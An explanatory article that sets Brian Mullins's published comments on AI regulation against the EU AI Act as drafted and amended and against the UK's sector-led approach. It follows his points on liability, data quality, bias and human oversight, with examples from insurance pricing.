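# Brian Mullins on AI regulation: the EU AI Act, the UK approach and the Bletchley summit

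## Who Brian Mullins is and the two models of AI regulation he compares

Brian Mullins is an American engineer and entrepreneur who ran Mind Foundry, an artificial intelligence company in Oxford, from 2019 until early 2025. In that job he occasionally commented on how governments should regulate AI, and most of those comments concern two models. The European Union's AI Act is a horizontal law, meaning that it applies to AI across all industries. The United Kingdom chose sector-led regulation, which leaves AI to the regulators that already oversee each industry, such as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for insurers. Mullins praised parts of the EU's draft law and criticised others, and later spoke well of the UK's approach. He compared the two as a supplier whose customers had to satisfy a regulator before they could use his company's products, not as a lawyer or policy researcher.

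### From augmented reality to Mind Foundry

In *What's Beautiful About AI?*, on the podcast Beauty At Work, Mullins says he grew up in Southern California and studied engineering at the US Merchant Marine Academy. In *Testimony of Brian Mullins, CEO of DAQRI*, Mullins (2016) told a US Senate committee that he joined the Department of Transportation in 1997 and then worked for the navy's Space and Naval Warfare Systems Command. There he came across early forms of augmented reality, which lays digital information over a person's view of the real world. He and some friends later started a business repairing factory automation and robots, and he told the senators he was dismayed to see workers left behind as the factory floors changed.

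In 2010 he founded DAQRI, a Los Angeles company best known for a hard hat with augmented-reality lenses that showed industrial workers instructions on top of the equipment in front of them. At the Senate hearing he also made his earliest known remark on regulating a technology, saying that consumers would use augmented reality differently from factories, so the rules should be "tailored instead of painted with a broad brush". The remark was not about AI and doesn't prove anything about his later views, but he showed a similar preference for fitting rules to uses when he spoke about the UK.

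The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that Mullins had resigned as chief executive of DAQRI, that Roy Ashok was taking over, and that Mullins would remain an adviser and board member. The references in VRARwiki, an online encyclopedia of virtual and augmented reality, date the resignation to October 2017 and the company's closure to 2019. Mullins moved to Mind Foundry in 2019. He told Beauty At Work that when he heard its founders were looking for a chief executive, it took him about 30 seconds to want to be part of it.

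### What the company sells, and to whom

Stephen Roberts and Maike Osborne, both professors of machine learning at Oxford, founded Mind Foundry (older company documents give Osborne's first name as Michael). The University of Oxford's *Oxford spinout opens R&D lab to apply AI to global issues* (2023) dates the spin-out to 2016. The company says it builds AI for high-stakes uses, where a mistake can harm someone's health or finances, or affect a whole population. Mullins argues that the makers of such a system should treat it as engineers treat any safety-critical machine, which means knowing how it reaches a decision and how it might fail.

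The company chose its methods for this reason. Kahn (2023), in *Why generative A.I. isn't ready for 'high stakes'*, describes many of them as older statistical models that are less fashionable than deep learning but far easier to inspect. Roberts told him that the models can also flag when a prediction is uncertain, or when a case lies in a part of the data where they are likely to be less reliable. Mullins contrasted them with generative systems such as ChatGPT, which he called "absolutely not appropriate in high stakes" because they produce false information that sounds confident. He was judging the chatbots of February 2023, which were also his company's competition.

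Insurers have been both customers and owners of Mind Foundry. Mind Foundry (2020) announced a $13.6 million funding round led by Aioi Nissay Dowa, a Japanese insurer that planned to make the company's platform central to its digital strategy. In 2023 the two companies and the insurer's European subsidiary, which specialises in motor insurance, opened a research lab in Oxford. According to *Mind Foundry*, a profile in the trade magazine Insurance Post, the company offers insurers tools for pricing, claims and fraud detection, along with AI governance and explainability (how far people can understand why a system produced a given result).

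Regulation is therefore part of Mind Foundry's sales pitch. Kahn reports that insurers need underwriting models their regulators can understand, so that they can show they are not discriminating unfairly or taking on too much risk. The company's guide for insurers, *Navigating the AI Trust Fall in Insurance*, offers the firm as a "backstop" at a time of increasing regulation. Rules that reward explainable models help Mind Foundry because it makes them, but rules that deter insurers from using machine learning shrink its market. The company therefore has good commercial reasons to want regulation that is firm about explainability and comes from regulators its customers already know how to deal with. Mullins's praise for the UK model coincides with that interest and should be weighed with it in mind. The motive is an inference from the business, though, and he may well have held the same opinions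 without it.

Defence has been Mind Foundry's other main line of work, and it has become more prominent since Mullins left. By August 2026 the company's home page, *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security*, was aimed at military and security customers and did not mention insurance.

### When he left

UKTN's podcast episode *Should the UK import AI from abroad?*, dated 28 January 2025, introduces Mullins as chief executive of Mind Foundry. Endole's company-data page *Mind Foundry Limited* records that he resigned as a director on 28 February. By April, the company's *Leadership Team* page named Jiro Okochi as chairman and interim chief executive. Okochi, the founder of a financial software company, had joined the board in October 2024. Mullins therefore stopped being chief executive between late January and April 2025, most likely at the end of February, since executives usually give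 up the job and the board seat together.

His current job is less clear. AWE's *Brian Mullins*, a speaker profile from an augmented-reality conference, presents him as DAQRI's founder and lists no current employer. Articles Mind Foundry has posted since he left are not evidence of his views, and its earlier articles are only weak evidence unless they quote him.

### The UK's AI white paper

The UK government published its AI white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in March 2023. A white paper is a statement of policy. This one created no new regulator, and it placed no new legal duties on companies. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply with the powers they already had:

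- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and its operators should keep checking for risks throughout its life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation uses AI, and should be able to understand its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
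- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to dispute a harmful decision.

The reasoning is that the danger comes from how AI is used. In the white paper's example, a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar program that helps with medical diagnosis. The government left the rules for diagnosis to a health regulator because it knows the subject.

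Ministers proposed central support functions to limit the risk that a dozen regulators would interpret the five short principles differently. The government would monitor the framework, assess risks that cut across sectors, look for new ones, help innovators navigate the rules and keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries. It chose not to begin with a legal duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but expected to introduce one later, when parliament had time.

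*The regulation of AI in UK insurance*, a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls this a less centralised approach than the EU's and notes that financial regulators supervise AI within their existing frameworks. The approach suits insurance unusually well because every insurer already needs authorisation and answers to a regulator whose staff understand statistical models of risk, while recruitment has no equivalent body. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, do not belong to any one sector, and the government discussed the most capable of them separately at the Bletchley summit in November 2023.

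### The EU AI Act

The European Commission presented its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Futurium's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary on a Commission website, describes the draft as a common set of rules for AI-driven products and services in all industries. The Council approved the final version on 21 May 2024, according to CFG's *The EU AI Act*, and the law entered into force that August.

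*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act builds on Europe's product-safety regime. The maker of a lift or a toy has to show that the product meets the legal requirements before selling it, and the Act extends the same idea to software. How much a maker has to show depends on how much harm the use could cause. The EU calls this a risk-based approach, and it has four tiers.

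| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; inferring the emotions of pupils or employees | Banned, with narrow exceptions | February 2025 |
| High risk | Pricing life or health insurance; screening job applicants; safety components of medical devices | Checks before sale and monitoring afterwards | December 2027 for listed uses, August 2028 for regulated products |
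| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026 for most duties |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | None specific to the tier | Not applicable |

Most of the Act's obligations apply to high-risk systems. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* lists what these systems need: a conformity assessment, a risk-management system, data governance, logging, information for users and effective human oversight. The Act divides these duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. If Mind Foundry sold a life-insurance pricing model to an insurer in France, it would be the provider and would have to document the model, have it assessed and monitor its performance. The insurer, as deployer, would have to follow the instructions, assign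 competent people to oversee the model, keep the logs and assess the effect on its customers' fundamental rights before first use. If the insurer changed the model substantially or sold it under its own brand, it would also take on the provider's duties.

Much of Mind Foundry's work would fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The list of high-risk uses includes life and health insurance but not motor insurance, the speciality of the company's European insurance partner. The Act also exempts AI built solely for military, defence or national security purposes. The company therefore had less directly at stake in the high-risk rules than its talk of high-stakes AI would suggest.

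Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which were not in the 2021 draft. They must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, its provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

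Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for breaking most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Giving the authorities misleading information can cost €7.5 million or 1%. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. Endole puts Mind Foundry's 2024 turnover at £7.6 million, with 85 employees. If Mind Foundry counted as a small or medium-sized company, its maximum fine for a high-risk breach would be 3% of turnover, about £228,000. Under the large-company rule, the maximum would be €15 million, more than its turnover for the year.

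The Irish law firm MHC's *Artificial Intelligence Annual Review 2025* (2026) records that the Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its general-purpose duties in August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

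The two models are more alike than their labels suggest. Both tie the rules to how AI is used, and the EU also relies on sector regulators to some extent. When a bank or insurer uses a high-risk system in its financial services, the national financial supervisor normally enforces the Act. The models differ in who writes the requirements and when those requirements apply. EU legislators have fixed a list of high-risk uses, and a provider has to prove compliance before selling a system for one of them. A British insurer can buy such a system, for example a pricing model, without that step, and the FCA judges the results under the rules it applies to the insurer's other conduct.

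### The record of what he said

Mullins's known statements on AI are few. In Mind Foundry's November 2020 funding announcement, he said that AI could transform the insurance industry but did not mention regulation. His earliest comment on regulating AI is probably his review of the EU's draft law for The European magazine, *Spotlight on Europe's AI regulation*. The magazine's website shows the date 14 July 2025, but he writes as chief executive about a law still in draft, so the article must be older. His remark to Kahn about generative AI dates from February 2023. He praised the UK's "very pragmatic approach" in Insurance Times while the EU was still negotiating its law. InsurTech Digital's interview *AI and insurance*, on how insurers use the technology, is undated. So is his interview on Beauty At Work, recorded after ChatGPT had become famous, in which he dismisses the idea that superintelligence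 is near. The last is the UKTN podcast of 28 January 2025, five days before the first duties under the AI Act began to apply.

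## Mullins's review of the EU's draft AI law

Mullins's fullest statement on regulation is his article in The European reviewing the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. He welcomed most of the draft and listed what he thought the Commission still had to fix.

Two details show that Mullins wrote the article well before July 2025, the date on the magazine's website. He defines AI as the April 2021 draft did, as software built with machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods or statistical methods. Later that year, a compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2021), where national governments negotiate, narrowed the definition to exclude traditional software. He also wonders whether the UK will use the EU's rules as a starting point for its own framework, which suggests that he wrote before the UK's white paper of March 2023. The most likely date is 2021, in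 the months after the draft appeared. The article therefore reviews the draft rather than the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which changed several of the provisions he criticised.

### What he praised

Mullins was pleased that the Commission had "approached more than 1,000 stakeholders", because he thought companies would innovate around any rules written by people who didn't understand the technology. More precisely, the Commission held an open consultation on an earlier policy paper in 2020 and received 1,215 responses.

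He also liked the draft's focus on transparency. He said systems that detect emotions or categorise people would have to tell people they were dealing with AI and give regulators thorough documentation. This combines two sets of duties that *European Union* (Library of Congress, 2021), a summary of the draft, separates: mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and lighter transparency rules for less risky ones. An emotion detector needed the full documentation only if its use was also on the high-risk list, and the draft listed it only for police, border and asylum authorities. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, objected that all systems this intrusive should have counted as high-risk "at the very least". The final Act did put emotion recognition on the list, so his description fits it better than the draft.

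He was less convincing when he argued that the draft's definition of AI "enables humans to understand how the machine is learning". The definition only determined which software the law covered, and it included opaque neural networks as well as short lists of rules. Article 13 contained the duty to make systems interpretable, and that duty served the organisation using the system. Mullins thought that if a recruitment system were rejecting everyone without a degree, the recruiter should be able to see the rule and change it, but that the people the system affected should also be able to understand the decision.

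Mullins cited figures that 93% of UK and US organisations considered AI a priority while 51% lacked the right mix of talent. He welcomed having part of the training effort "mandated in law", though the draft required very little training. EU legislators later added a general duty, and from February 2025 companies had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, then softened the duty because of the burden on smaller firms. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

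Mullins was also encouraged by the draft's tighter control of systems that keep learning after release. The draft required their developers to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs come back as its training data. For example, if an insurer's model rejects most applicants from one town, the insurer collects few records from there that could show the model was wrong. The draft also required a new assessment when a high-risk system changed substantially, unless the provider had planned the change and included it in the original assessment. This second rule is close to Mullins's own demand that companies identify in advance how their products will evolve. The final Act keeps both the feedback-loop rule and the reassessment rule.

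Finally, he applauded mandatory requirements for high-risk systems before they reach the market. He reasoned that AI is usually one feature of a larger product, so a regulator who looks only at the product can miss harms from the AI component, such as learned racism or environmental damage. The Act only partly follows this reasoning. Its strict duties depend on how a system is used, so they cover a biased component in a recruitment tool but not in a music app. The draft left environmental impact to voluntary codes. Under the Omnibus, most high-risk systems already on sale before the duties start will also be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

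### His objections and the final law

Mullins made five main objections. The draft had already dealt with some of them in part, which he didn't always acknowledge.

| Objection | April 2021 draft | Act as amended in July 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear who is responsible, makers or users | Separate duties for each | More duties for users; suppliers must cooperate | Mostly met for compliance, not for compensation |
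| No recourse for individuals | No complaint or explanation right | Both rights, with limits | Partly met |
| Exemption for uses "authorised by law" | Covered several crime-fighting uses, but not emotion recognition | Covers emotion recognition too, with safeguards | Remains, and is wider |
| No accepted meaning of "high-quality" data | Four criteria, worded as absolutes | Softer criteria tied to the system's purpose | Partly met |
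| Too much faith in human oversight | Override, stop function, warning about over-reliance | Adds trained overseers with authority to act | Partly met |

### Makers, users and the people affected

Mullins asked whether the maker of an AI system or the company that uses it would answer for a breach. The draft, the European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), gave a partial answer. Article 1 provided for obligations on the "operators" of high-risk systems, a term that covered users as well as providers. Article 29 required users to follow a system's instructions, give it relevant data, monitor it and keep its logs. Mullins found the division of responsibility unclear, as did the Council, whose compromise text reworked the definitions of provider and user to clarify their roles.

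The final Act calls users "deployers" and gives them more duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell individuals when a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. Insurers and banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules already imposed on them by financial law. The Omnibus also clarified that when a customer alters a system so much that the customer becomes its new provider, the original maker must normally hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing.

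Mullins had a related worry about how much of a decision the AI makes. It might contribute a small part to a mostly human process or do nearly everything, and he thought the law had to measure the effect of the whole process. Under the legislators' simpler approach, a system on the high-risk list can escape the strict duties if it only does something minor, such as preparing files for a person to assess, unless it profiles people. This recognises the difference he described, but it doesn't measure the combined effect of the person and the machine.

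Mullins's strongest complaint was about individual recourse. The 2021 draft gave people affected by an AI system no right to complain or to ask for an explanation, and left them to rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Mullins argued that this would not protect anyone from irresponsible choices in a model's design. A model can be badly built without breaking data protection law, although the GDPR is a little stronger than he allowed. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and lets people claim compensation for unlawful use of their data.

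The final Act has two provisions on this. Article 85, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling or compensation. Article 86, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to an explanation. If a French insurer uses a high-risk pricing model and refuses someone life insurance, the applicant can ask the insurer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The request goes to the insurer, not the model's maker, so the applicant may learn little about how the maker built the model, the stage Mullins worried about.

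The right took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the section that classifies systems as high-risk won't apply to the listed uses until December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed it. It is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* considers the rights in the Act limited compared with those in the GDPR. In the European Commission's *Recital 170*, the legislators defend this by saying that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" for people whom AI harms. The Commission itself had seen a gap, and in September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Claimants would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk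 system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

A revised Product Liability Directive partly fills this gap. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, it treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Compensation covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Mullins's objection about compensation still largely stands, because the directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The refused insurance applicant would have to turn to privacy, discrimination or contract law.

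### Uses "authorised by law"

Mullins's last objection was to the exemption of applications "authorised by law" from the transparency rules. He feared that it let each state decide what was lawful and that corrupt governments could abuse it. He gave the example of police outside the EU who reportedly used emotion detection to judge whether detainees were guilty.

The example fits the draft badly. Article 52 let the authorities use several kinds of system, including biometric categorisation, against crime without telling people, but it did not exempt emotion recognition. The final Act does exempt it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a deployer need not tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them if the law permits its use to detect, prevent or investigate crime. The legislators also required "appropriate safeguards" for other people's rights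 and compliance with EU law. The exemption removes only the duty to inform, so a police force would still have to meet the high-risk requirements once they apply. Even so, this is the only one of his objections on which the final Act is further from his position than the draft was.

### Data quality and the gender example

Mullins answered "no" to the question of whether high-quality datasets exist. He meant that the term has no widely accepted technical definition, which would make the law hard to understand and enforce. But Article 10 of the draft did specify requirements for data, which had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. The real problem was that no large dataset is free of errors, so a provider could never have complied with the literal wording.

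The final wording is more realistic. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" for the system's purpose. Providers must also record where the data came from, state what they assume it measures, look for harmful bias and take steps against it. These requirements let an inspector check data quality, but they don't specify how representative is sufficient. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and their delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission's plain-language summary on the same page still describes the requirement as "high-quality" data that is "free of errors", omitting "to the best extent possible".

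His second point about data was that deleting a sensitive column does not remove bias. If a company removes gender, a model can still infer it from salary or age. In an invented example, 500 women and 500 men applied for a financial product, and the company refused 40% of the women and 20% of the men. 70% of the women and 30% of the men have low salaries. A developer deletes gender from the data and trains a model to predict refusals from salary alone.

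Among the 500 low earners, the company refused 140 of the 350 women and 30 of the 150 men, or 34% overall. Among the high earners, it refused 60 of the 150 women and 70 of the 350 men, or 26%. The model therefore gives low earners a higher risk of refusal, although salary played no part in the original decisions. Its average predicted refusal rate is 31.6% for women and 28.4% for men, so deleting gender has cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 3.2. Real data has many more clues to gender, such as occupation and part-time work. If together they identified gender correctly 90% of the time for both sexes, the gap would be 12.8 points.

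So Mullins was right about deletion, but he went too far in calling it "impossible to remove bias from existing data sets". A developer who keeps the gender column for testing can measure the gap and reduce it, even if some bias remains. The draft law likewise allowed providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. Providers and deployers may use such data only if alternatives like synthetic data won't work, and they must secure it, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Gender is not specially protected data, so ordinary privacy rules apply to it.

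### Human oversight and his alternative

Mullins doubted that "human oversight" was the most valuable role for a person. He thought people step in either when the system does not know how to do a task or when they decide they should. They may bring their own biases to the decision, or act too slowly to matter.

Article 14 of the draft already covered part of this. It required overseers to understand the system's limits, be able to override or stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of public services, found that the draft put little emphasis on what overseers had to do. The final Act partly fixes that by requiring trained overseers with real authority. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page deals with people who trust the machine too readily, but Mullins was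 also worried about people who overrule it because of their own prejudices. Neither the draft nor the final article addresses that problem directly.

Mullins proposed what he called "Human/AI collaboration", in which a system learns when it needs human guidance, how to work without it and how to communicate with other agents. He gave no technical detail. In the usual version of the idea, the system estimates its chance of error on each case and refers the case to a person when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of a review. Suppose a wrong decision on an insurance claim costs £2,000 and a review costs £50. If the reviewer never made mistakes, the system should refer a claim whenever its chance of error exceeded 2.5%. If the reviewer were wrong 1% of the time, those mistakes would add an average of £20 to the cost of each review, and the threshold would rise to 3.5%. The system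 can then learn from the reviewer's decisions and refer similar cases less often.

This would direct people's attention to where it is most useful, and it suits Mind Foundry, whose models can flag uncertain predictions. It only works if the system estimates its own error well, because a model that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case won't flag it. It also doesn't solve the problem of human bias, since the person consulted may be as prejudiced as the overseer Mullins was criticising, and the system would learn from that person's answers. The Act allows for his method, because Article 14 lets providers build oversight measures into the system. But the method could not replace oversight, since a person must still be able to step in when the system has not flagged a case.

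## Why Mullins prefers the UK's sector-led approach

Mullins explained his preference for the UK's approach in two short statements to Insurance Times, a British trade magazine, one in 2023 and the other probably in March 2024. He liked that the UK was leaving the regulation of AI in insurance to people who already understood the industry.

### What he said and when

In the earlier Insurance Times article, Mullins said he was "pleasantly surprised" by the UK's pragmatism. He thought a government regulator was unlikely to have "the depth of knowledge required" to regulate AI effectively. But industry regulators "already oversee models for statistical analysis of risk", so he expected them to work out fairly easily what difference AI made, if any. He added that people can only understand the impact of high-stakes AI if they understand the industry where it is used.

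The article mentions a £100 million AI taskforce that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched in April 2023, and it treats the EU's rules as unfinished. EU negotiators reached agreement that December, so Mullins was speaking between April and December. He probably had the March white paper in mind, but he doesn't name it.

Mullins had already warned in his review of the EU draft that companies innovate around regulators who don't understand a technology. His remedy then was to consult widely before writing a single law for everyone. By 2023 he preferred to rely on the regulators who knew each industry.

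The second statement is in Insurance Times' *UK has 'right approach' to AI versus EU's legislation*. Only the headline, a one-line summary and the opening sentence can be read without registering. Mullins says the UK "has got its approach right" and that the "real risks" lie in the use of AI, not in the technology. He doesn't mention the white paper there either. The contrast with the EU is in the headline, which may be the magazine's wording.

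The article is undated, but its number in the magazine's sequence comes just after that of a column by the editor, Katie Scott. Scott cites a report of 29 February 2024 and says the EU's final text is still under review, which suggests the article dates from March 2024. An Insurance Times piece about the Labour government elected that July has a higher number, which is consistent with that date.

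UKTN's summary of Mullins's January 2025 interview does not mention UK or EU regulation, so it does not show whether he still held his 2024 opinion. It covers the ethics of AI, the need for precision in high-risk uses, the economic effects of American dominance and his view that there were reasons to be positive about Donald Trump's election.

### The argument

Taken together, the two statements make roughly this argument:

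1. The risks of AI come from how people use it, not from the technology itself.
2. Nobody can judge a use of AI without understanding the industry it belongs to.
3. Industry regulators have that understanding, and a central government regulator probably would not.
4. Existing industry regulators should therefore oversee AI.

Mullins never set it out like this, and the opening claim comes from an article published months after the rest.

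That claim doesn't favour the UK as much as it seems to, because the EU AI Act's high-risk tier also regulates uses. It covers a model that prices life insurance but not a spam filter that uses the same statistical method. The main exception is the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, which apply to a large language model whatever its customers do with it. EU negotiators were working on those duties when Mullins spoke in 2023, and the Insurance Times article mentions one of them, a requirement to disclose copyrighted training material. He may have been reacting to the addition of these duties, which would explain why he welcomed most of the 2021 draft and later preferred the UK's approach, but he doesn't say so.

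The claim is also in tension with his earlier warning that a regulator who looks only at a product can miss harm from the AI component inside it. Suppose 20 insurers buy the same fraud-detection model and it wrongly flags people with foreign surnames. Each case might look like one insurer's problem, although the fault is in the model they share. The two positions are compatible if the insurance regulator examines components as well as products, and a specialist may well do that better than a generalist. But the insurance regulator would still struggle to trace a component to its maker, or to notice that a bank and a recruitment agency had bought it too.

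Mullins's argument about industry knowledge is stronger. Whether a motor insurer should charge a 19-year-old three times as much as a 45-year-old depends on claims data and on what insurance is for, and the FCA has people who work on such questions. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers' finances, must also approve an insurer's own model before the insurer can use it to calculate how much capital to hold.

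Pricing models need no such approval, though, so regulators oversee the models that set customers' premiums less directly than his remark implies. The Bank issued principles for managing model risk in 2023, but Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) describes them as principles for banks. Experience with statistical models is also less useful when an insurer uses a language model to negotiate a claim.

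Mullins presumably meant a single regulator for all AI when he drew a contrast with "a government regulator", because the FCA is itself a public body with powers from parliament. The EU hasn't created a single AI regulator for insurers either. Their usual financial supervisors will normally enforce the Act, so his point about knowledge applies mainly to the legislators who wrote the requirements.

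### Motor and life insurance under the two systems

Two pricing models show how much this matters. One sets motor premiums from a driver's age, address, car and claims history, while the other sets life premiums and also uses medical records.

In the UK, both have to satisfy the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The insurer must be able to show that its policies offer fair value and that customers can understand what they are buying. The rules don't mention AI, but they restrict what a model can do. A 2022 rule also bans motor insurers from charging existing customers more at renewal than they would charge an equivalent new customer. If the model would quote a new customer £600, the insurer can't use a prediction that an equivalent existing customer won't shop around to charge them £680.

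Data protection law treats the two models differently. Norton Rose Fulbright's *AI update* explains that the UK has replaced its general restriction on fully automated decisions with a right to safeguards, except where the decision relies on information such as health data. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to GLACIS (2026), an AI compliance company. A motor insurer can therefore let its model make a significant decision alone, such as refusing cover, if it tells the customer and lets them contest the decision and have a person review it. A life insurer whose model uses medical records needs the applicant's explicit consent or another narrow legal ground to do the same.

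Equality law bars both insurers from setting premiums by sex or race. It lets them take account of age and disability if they have relevant evidence about the risk, so a life insurer with such evidence may charge someone with diabetes more. Indirect discrimination is a harder problem. A motor insurer whose model relies on postcodes may charge an ethnic minority more on average without using ethnicity, and would then have to justify that effect. Pinsent Masons notes that the equality regulator has limited resources and doesn't count insurance among its AI priorities. The firm adds that a discriminatory model would probably breach the FCA's principles too, so the FCA can step in where the equality regulator is unlikely to.

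Under the EU AI Act, the life model is high-risk and the motor model is not.

| Rules | Motor pricing model | Life pricing model |
|---|---|---|
| FCA rules, including the Consumer Duty | Fair value; no higher price for renewing customers | Fair value |
| UK data protection | Fully automated decisions allowed with safeguards | Stricter limits, because the model uses health data |
| UK equality law | No pricing by sex or race; evidence needed for age and disability | The same |
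| EU AI Act | No high-risk duties | Checks before sale, human oversight and a right to an explanation, from December 2027 |

Mind Foundry's *The Impact of UK and EU AI Regulations on Insurers* describes AI for "risk assessment and insurance pricing" as high-risk, without limiting this to life and health insurance as the Act does. A motor insurer that took this literally could pay for checks the Act doesn't require. The post also recommends outside partners to reduce the burden of monitoring models, a service Mind Foundry had an interest in selling. It doesn't quote Mullins, so the mistake is the company's and not necessarily his.

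For motor insurance, the EU's approach is also largely sector-led. In August 2025, the EU's insurance authority published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk tier, which is close to what Mullins praised the UK for doing. The two systems differ more over life insurance, because only the EU will require checks on AI systems before they are sold. A British insurer has to assess the policy it sells, but it can examine the model behind the policy only as far as the model's supplier allows.

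A British company that sells in both the UK and the EU can't take full advantage of the UK's flexibility, because the Act also applies to suppliers outside the EU when their systems' output is used there. In the 2023 Insurance Times article, Roi Amir, chief executive of the insurance technology company Sprout.ai, called the UK's approach "a good place to start" but wanted it aligned with Europe's for this reason.

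### The case against it

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, examined the government's plan in 2023. It described the UK's existing regulators and laws as a "diffuse network", according to Futurum Group's *UK AI Regulations Criticized*. The institute worried about the gaps in that network. Recruitment, for example, has no equivalent of the FCA. An applicant whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly may have to choose between a data protection complaint and an employment tribunal, and may not know that an AI system was involved. Mullins was speaking to an insurance magazine, and his reasoning is much less persuasive for industries like recruitment.

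The legal scholar Ann Kristin Glenster made a different complaint in *Written evidence for the Office for Artificial Intelligence* (Glenster, 2023), prepared for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. She objected that the white paper's five principles were vague and didn't make clear, for example, whether "fairness" required a system to be free of bias. She added that the principles had no legal force, and that regulators could choose which ones applied to them and might turn to AI only after dealing with the duties parliament had given them.

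Glenster thought the "due regard" duty ministers planned for later would be too weak and would come after harmful systems were already in use. The submission proposed requiring companies to publish risk assessments, allowing the public to challenge them, and allowing regulators to fine companies that ignored the principles.

Glenster nevertheless called applying the principles through established regulators "a sensible approach". The objection is therefore more to how little the white paper required of regulators than to Mullins's choice of them. A regulator can understand a harmful system well but lack the power or obligation to act.

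UK Finance's *AI Whitepaper* (2023), the banking industry's response to the same consultation, gives the main reply. UK Finance, which represents more than 300 firms, argued that guidance from regulators can take account of each industry's existing rules more easily than a single law covering every industry, and can change faster than an act of parliament. It pointed out that financial firms already had binding duties on fairness and vulnerable customers, whether or not the white paper's principles became law. Their regulators therefore needed only to fill specific gaps, not write a separate AI rulebook. UK Finance also feared that a badly designed duty to follow the principles would interfere with regulators' independence.

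This is a good answer to Glenster for finance, where the Consumer Duty has legal force and the principles add little to it. UK Finance conceded that other sectors might need stronger ways for people to get redress. Its members also benefit from lighter rules, but the UK's approach had support outside industry too. Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, defended it in *How the UK is getting AI regulation right*.

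UK Finance was less confident about vendors, warning that existing regulators might have no power to make them disclose information about their AI. A vendor might also in good faith regard its model as low-risk while a customer was using it for something serious. The customer would then be responsible for a system it couldn't properly inspect. UK Finance also called publicly available generative AI a "potential gap" that needed urgent review. Mind Foundry is an AI vendor, and in the UK most of the obligations fall on its customers.

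### What UK financial regulators have done since

The FCA spent much of 2025 helping firms experiment with AI. It set up a "Supercharged Sandbox", where they can try out AI with computing power and realistic data, and a scheme called AI Live Testing for systems closer to use. It also discussed new technologies with about 140 firms that year. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that firms found it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' AI fitted their own risk policies. UK Finance had predicted this problem. The FCA published the finding without adding any new expectations.

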